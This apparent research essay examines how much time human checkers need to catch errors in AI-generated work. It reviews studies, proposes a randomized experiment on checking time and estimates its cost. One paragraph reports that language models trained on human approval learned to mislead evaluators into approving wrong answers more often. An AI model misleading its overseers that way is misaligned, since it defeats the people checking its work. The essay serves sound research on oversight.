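*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) varied the error rate, which a throughput experiment also needs to do. The researchers showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The number of wrong attempts was randomly set at one, three or five, and the errors fell on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants guessed whether each attempt would succeed, saw the results, and then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

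The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference to the bids. Taken at face value, error rates of 10% and 50% would make the chance worth 45 and 25 cents, so people adjusted their bids much less than the difference in error rates would justify. However, their winnings also depended on how well they could write a prompt.

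These bids measure how much people trust a tool, which affects how long they would choose to check its work, but they don't measure checking itself. The researchers told participants which diagrams were wrong, set no checking times and recorded no detection rate. The lowest error rate they used was 10%, ten times the 1% that a test of rare errors might use.

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) has the closest existing design. Visitors to a website judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated, and after the first five pictures the site randomized the viewing time. The whole project collected 749,828 judgements from 50,444 people.

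| Viewing time | AI-generated images identified |
| --- | --- |
| 1 second | 72% |
| 5 seconds | 77% |
| 10 seconds | 80% |
| 20 seconds | 82% |

Accuracy on real photographs also rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds, then levelled off. This looks like an inspection-rate curve, and it differs by type of flaw, as the curves for chips did. Accuracy improved most with extra time for images of objects that couldn't work, such as a guitar with slack strings, and less for images with odd hands or waxy skin.

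But recognizing that a picture came from an AI system isn't the same as finding an error in it, and for much of the experiment half the pictures were AI-generated. People who had one second also did far better than chance, so the start-up time for a picture must usually be less than a second, though a contract or a program will need much longer.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, randomized time pressure on people with AI advice. Their 316 participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien, with or without a countdown. Under the countdown, participants over-relied more on recommendations they saw before answering than on other forms of AI help. The researchers found no such difference without the countdown. Because the study compared only two levels of time pressure, it can show the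 direction of an effect but not the shape of the curve or where it peaks.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) held the time limit constant and changed the AI system instead. People had between three and ten minutes to judge answers from language models before and after the models were trained on human approval. People approved wrong answers more often after the training, by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming tasks. The errors had become harder to catch within the limit. This could be because they took longer to find, or because people would have missed more of them even with unlimited time. Testing several time limits would have distinguished these explanations.

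*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies in this field for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A throughput experiment could easily have the same fault if its documents don't resemble real work.

### A design that would answer the question

The experimenters would assign each checker a time per item, from 15 seconds to several minutes. Each item would disappear when its time ran out, and the checker couldn't move on sooner. Checkers would have to mark where each error is and correct it. Otherwise a hurried checker who rejects items at random would appear to catch some errors.

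Each person should keep the same time limit throughout the experiment. In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without a countdown. After working under time pressure, they behaved much the same when it was removed. If people switched between fast and slow checking, their slow results could therefore reflect habits they formed while checking quickly.

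Each participant should also see only one error rate, perhaps 1%, 10% or 50%, because people have to check many items before they experience errors as rare. Everyone would need the same kind of feedback, since changing how often errors appear in the feedback changes how many errors people miss.

The faulty items would contain either natural AI errors, from a stock like the one described earlier, or human errors that take about as much work to confirm. Half the checkers would get each item with the sources behind it, and the other half would get only the item. Each item would carry an independently assigned label naming either a person or an AI system as its author.

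The AI label needs its own comparison because it can change both how long people look and what they do. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, gave 32 software practitioners the same human-written code with and without an AI label. They spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled version of the more complex code. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score who found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped. In a fixed-time experiment, the label can't add time, so any change in detection must come from how people use the time they have. They may well use it differently. Reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues ranked eight activities by the time they take, and running the code moved from an average rank of 5.98 for human-authored changes to 4.91 for AI-authored ones.

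Some items should go straight to the final audit without being checked. This unchecked arm shows how many errors the output contains without checking, and whether checkers introduce new ones. The auditors should judge the final version of every item, because people don't always act on what they notice. In the *EduPanel* experiment, experts changed 21% of their own ratings where the AI system was wrong and 17% where it was right, although they had said they disagreed with 44% of the planted errors.

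One more group should choose its own pace, so that the experiment measures how much people find when nobody sets their time as well as how much they can find.

### Results that would favour each view

If the curve's shape carries over, detection should rise with checking time and then flatten for both AI and human errors, though mean search times and ceilings could differ. A good test would be to fit the curve to half of the AI-written documents and use it to predict detection on the rest. If the prediction failed badly, each document might still have its own curve, but a team couldn't use those curves to set a quota for the next batch.

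Suppose instead that people without sources find 30% of the AI errors in six minutes and 33% in twenty, but find many more of the matched human errors with the extra time. That would be strong evidence that plausible AI errors are data-limited, especially if access to the sources raised the 33% to about 70%. If the sources didn't help either, the checkers might lack expertise, and the experimenters would need to compare specialists with non-specialists.

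The view that chosen effort matters most would gain support if people required to check for ten minutes found 80% of the errors, while people who set their own pace stopped after two minutes and found 30%. If this view is right, labels and beliefs about the error rate should mainly change how long people check and have little effect on what they find in a fixed time.

Real results might well support different views for different errors. An incorrect sum and an invented quotation in the same document could have quite different curves. The experimenters should therefore decide in advance how to group the errors, or they could pick whichever grouping favours their view.

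### What the experiment would cost

Estimating a detection rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 faulty items. At a prevalence of 1%, checkers must check 9,600 items to see that many. Testing five time levels that average two minutes per item therefore takes 48,000 checks, or 1,600 hours.

The next table divides up those hours and shows how many of the 96 errors checkers would catch at each level under three sets of assumptions.

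| Time per item | Hours of checking | κ = 5 min, ceiling 100% | The same, with half-minute start-up | κ = 3 min, ceiling 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 sec | 40 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 30 sec | 80 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 min | 160 | 17 | 9 | 16 |
| 2 min | 320 | 32 | 25 | 28 |
| 6 min 15 sec | 1,000 | 68 | 66 | 50 |

The short levels take little time to run and show a start-up time clearly. At 30 seconds, a start-up time makes the difference between nine catches and none. But the short levels show almost nothing about the ceiling, because the first part of the curve depends only on the ceiling divided by the mean search time, and that ratio is the same in the third and fifth columns. Finding the ceiling requires long checks, and at a prevalence of 10%, a 20-minute level would take 320 hours.

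These figures are too optimistic because they treat every check as independent. In Lijo's simulations of 16 workers doing 15 tasks each, ignoring differences between workers produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the right answer only 88% of the time. Faulty items also differ from one another. On the six coding tasks with silent defects, success ranged from 1 person in 12 to 9 in 12, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.15 between two people's results on the same defect. With that correlation, an experiment that showed each of 24 faulty documents to four people at every time level would need 1.45 times as many checks, or about 2,300 hours.

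Comparisons are also less precise than single estimates. If two detection rates are each known to within ten percentage points, the difference between them is known only to within about 14.

Crossing five checking times, three prevalences, two kinds of error, two levels of access to sources and two labels gives 120 combinations. With 96 faulty items in each, the experiment would take about 14,300 hours, nearly nine-tenths of them for the combinations at 1% prevalence. Crossing everything at 10% prevalence and varying only the checking time at 1% and 50% would reduce the total to about 2,900 hours, before adjusting for clustering and not counting the self-paced group or the auditors. At the $70 an hour that *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* paid its professional participants, the checking would cost about $204,000.

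Researchers who work with images can get such numbers far more easily. In one experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, each student in the low-prevalence group judged 960 cells, of which about 96 (10%) were cancerous.

### Cheaper designs

Making half the items faulty cuts the time needed to test the five time levels from 1,600 hours to 32. This gives a first look at the shape of the curve, but it leaves out the effect of faults being rare, so detection in real work could be much lower.

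Experimenters could also put about ten errors into each document, as Litvak did to test AI reviewers. With human reviewers, though, this would hide the cause of the cut-off, which is the time needed to understand each paper. Someone who needs four minutes for this would spend them once for ten errors, but in ordinary work they might spend four minutes on every paper and find nothing. Litvak's test also didn't measure false alarms, so its results can't be used to calculate the net value of a check.

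A hospital trial shows how to compare inspection times without an answer key. In *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2020), 1,027 patients were randomly assigned to a colonoscopy in which the doctor spent either six or nine minutes looking while withdrawing the scope, paced with a timer. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 27.1% of the six-minute patients and 36.6% of the nine-minute patients. Nobody knew how many patients had an adenoma, but randomization made the two groups alike on average, so the longer look very probably caused the difference.

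A company could do the same with its reviewers. It would only need to assign them different paces at random and count the real errors they catch each day at each pace. Cisco's fairly constant hourly catch came from reviewers who chose their own speed, so it can't show which pace yields the most. In the example with a half-minute start-up, reviewers would catch 1.27 errors a day at 190 items and 0.91 at 480. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 140 reviewer-days at each pace, or 14 working days for 20 reviewers split evenly between the two, and they would be doing work the company already pays for. The experiment wouldn't show how many errors escape or where the ceiling is.

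Logged times are even easier to collect, because nobody has to assign anything, but they are hard to interpret. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* analysed the records of 31,780 procedures. After adjusting for age, sex and bowel preparation, it found that each extra minute was associated with 14% higher odds of finding an adenoma. This is close to the randomized trial's figures, which work out at about 16% a minute. But the detection rates predicted by the records analysis for six, eight and ten minutes imply a rise of 20% to 30% a minute. Without the trial, it would be hard to tell which of the analysis's two estimates to believe.

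Code review logs may not record how long reviewers spend inspecting the code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code. As they gained experience, the time a review took to arrive rose about 3.5-fold, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The paper suggests that the code waited longer in the queue and was inspected for less time. Treating the delay as inspection time would make it seem that reviewers had become far more thorough.

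A change in workplace rules can sometimes substitute for randomization. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get less time per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. The examiners are doing real work with serious consequences, but a promotion may change more than the time they get, and a patent's validity often becomes clear only years later, if at all.

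AI systems are the cheapest checkers. Lijo's 540 sessions cost $9.27 at list prices. An AI version of the full experiment could therefore help debug the instructions, find faulty test items and choose useful time levels, but it couldn't measure how quickly a person understands a contract.

The most useful small experiment for finding the cut-off would test people only at the 30-second level. At 10% prevalence, 960 items contain 96 errors and take eight hours to check, shared among several people. If they find no errors, checking has a start-up time of about half a minute or more, and a reviewer who handles 960 such items a day adds nothing. Reviewers would be even less likely to find rarer errors. If they find about nine and can point to each one, half a minute is enough to begin searching, and the number of errors caught per day may still be rising with throughput even at this seemingly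 absurd pace.
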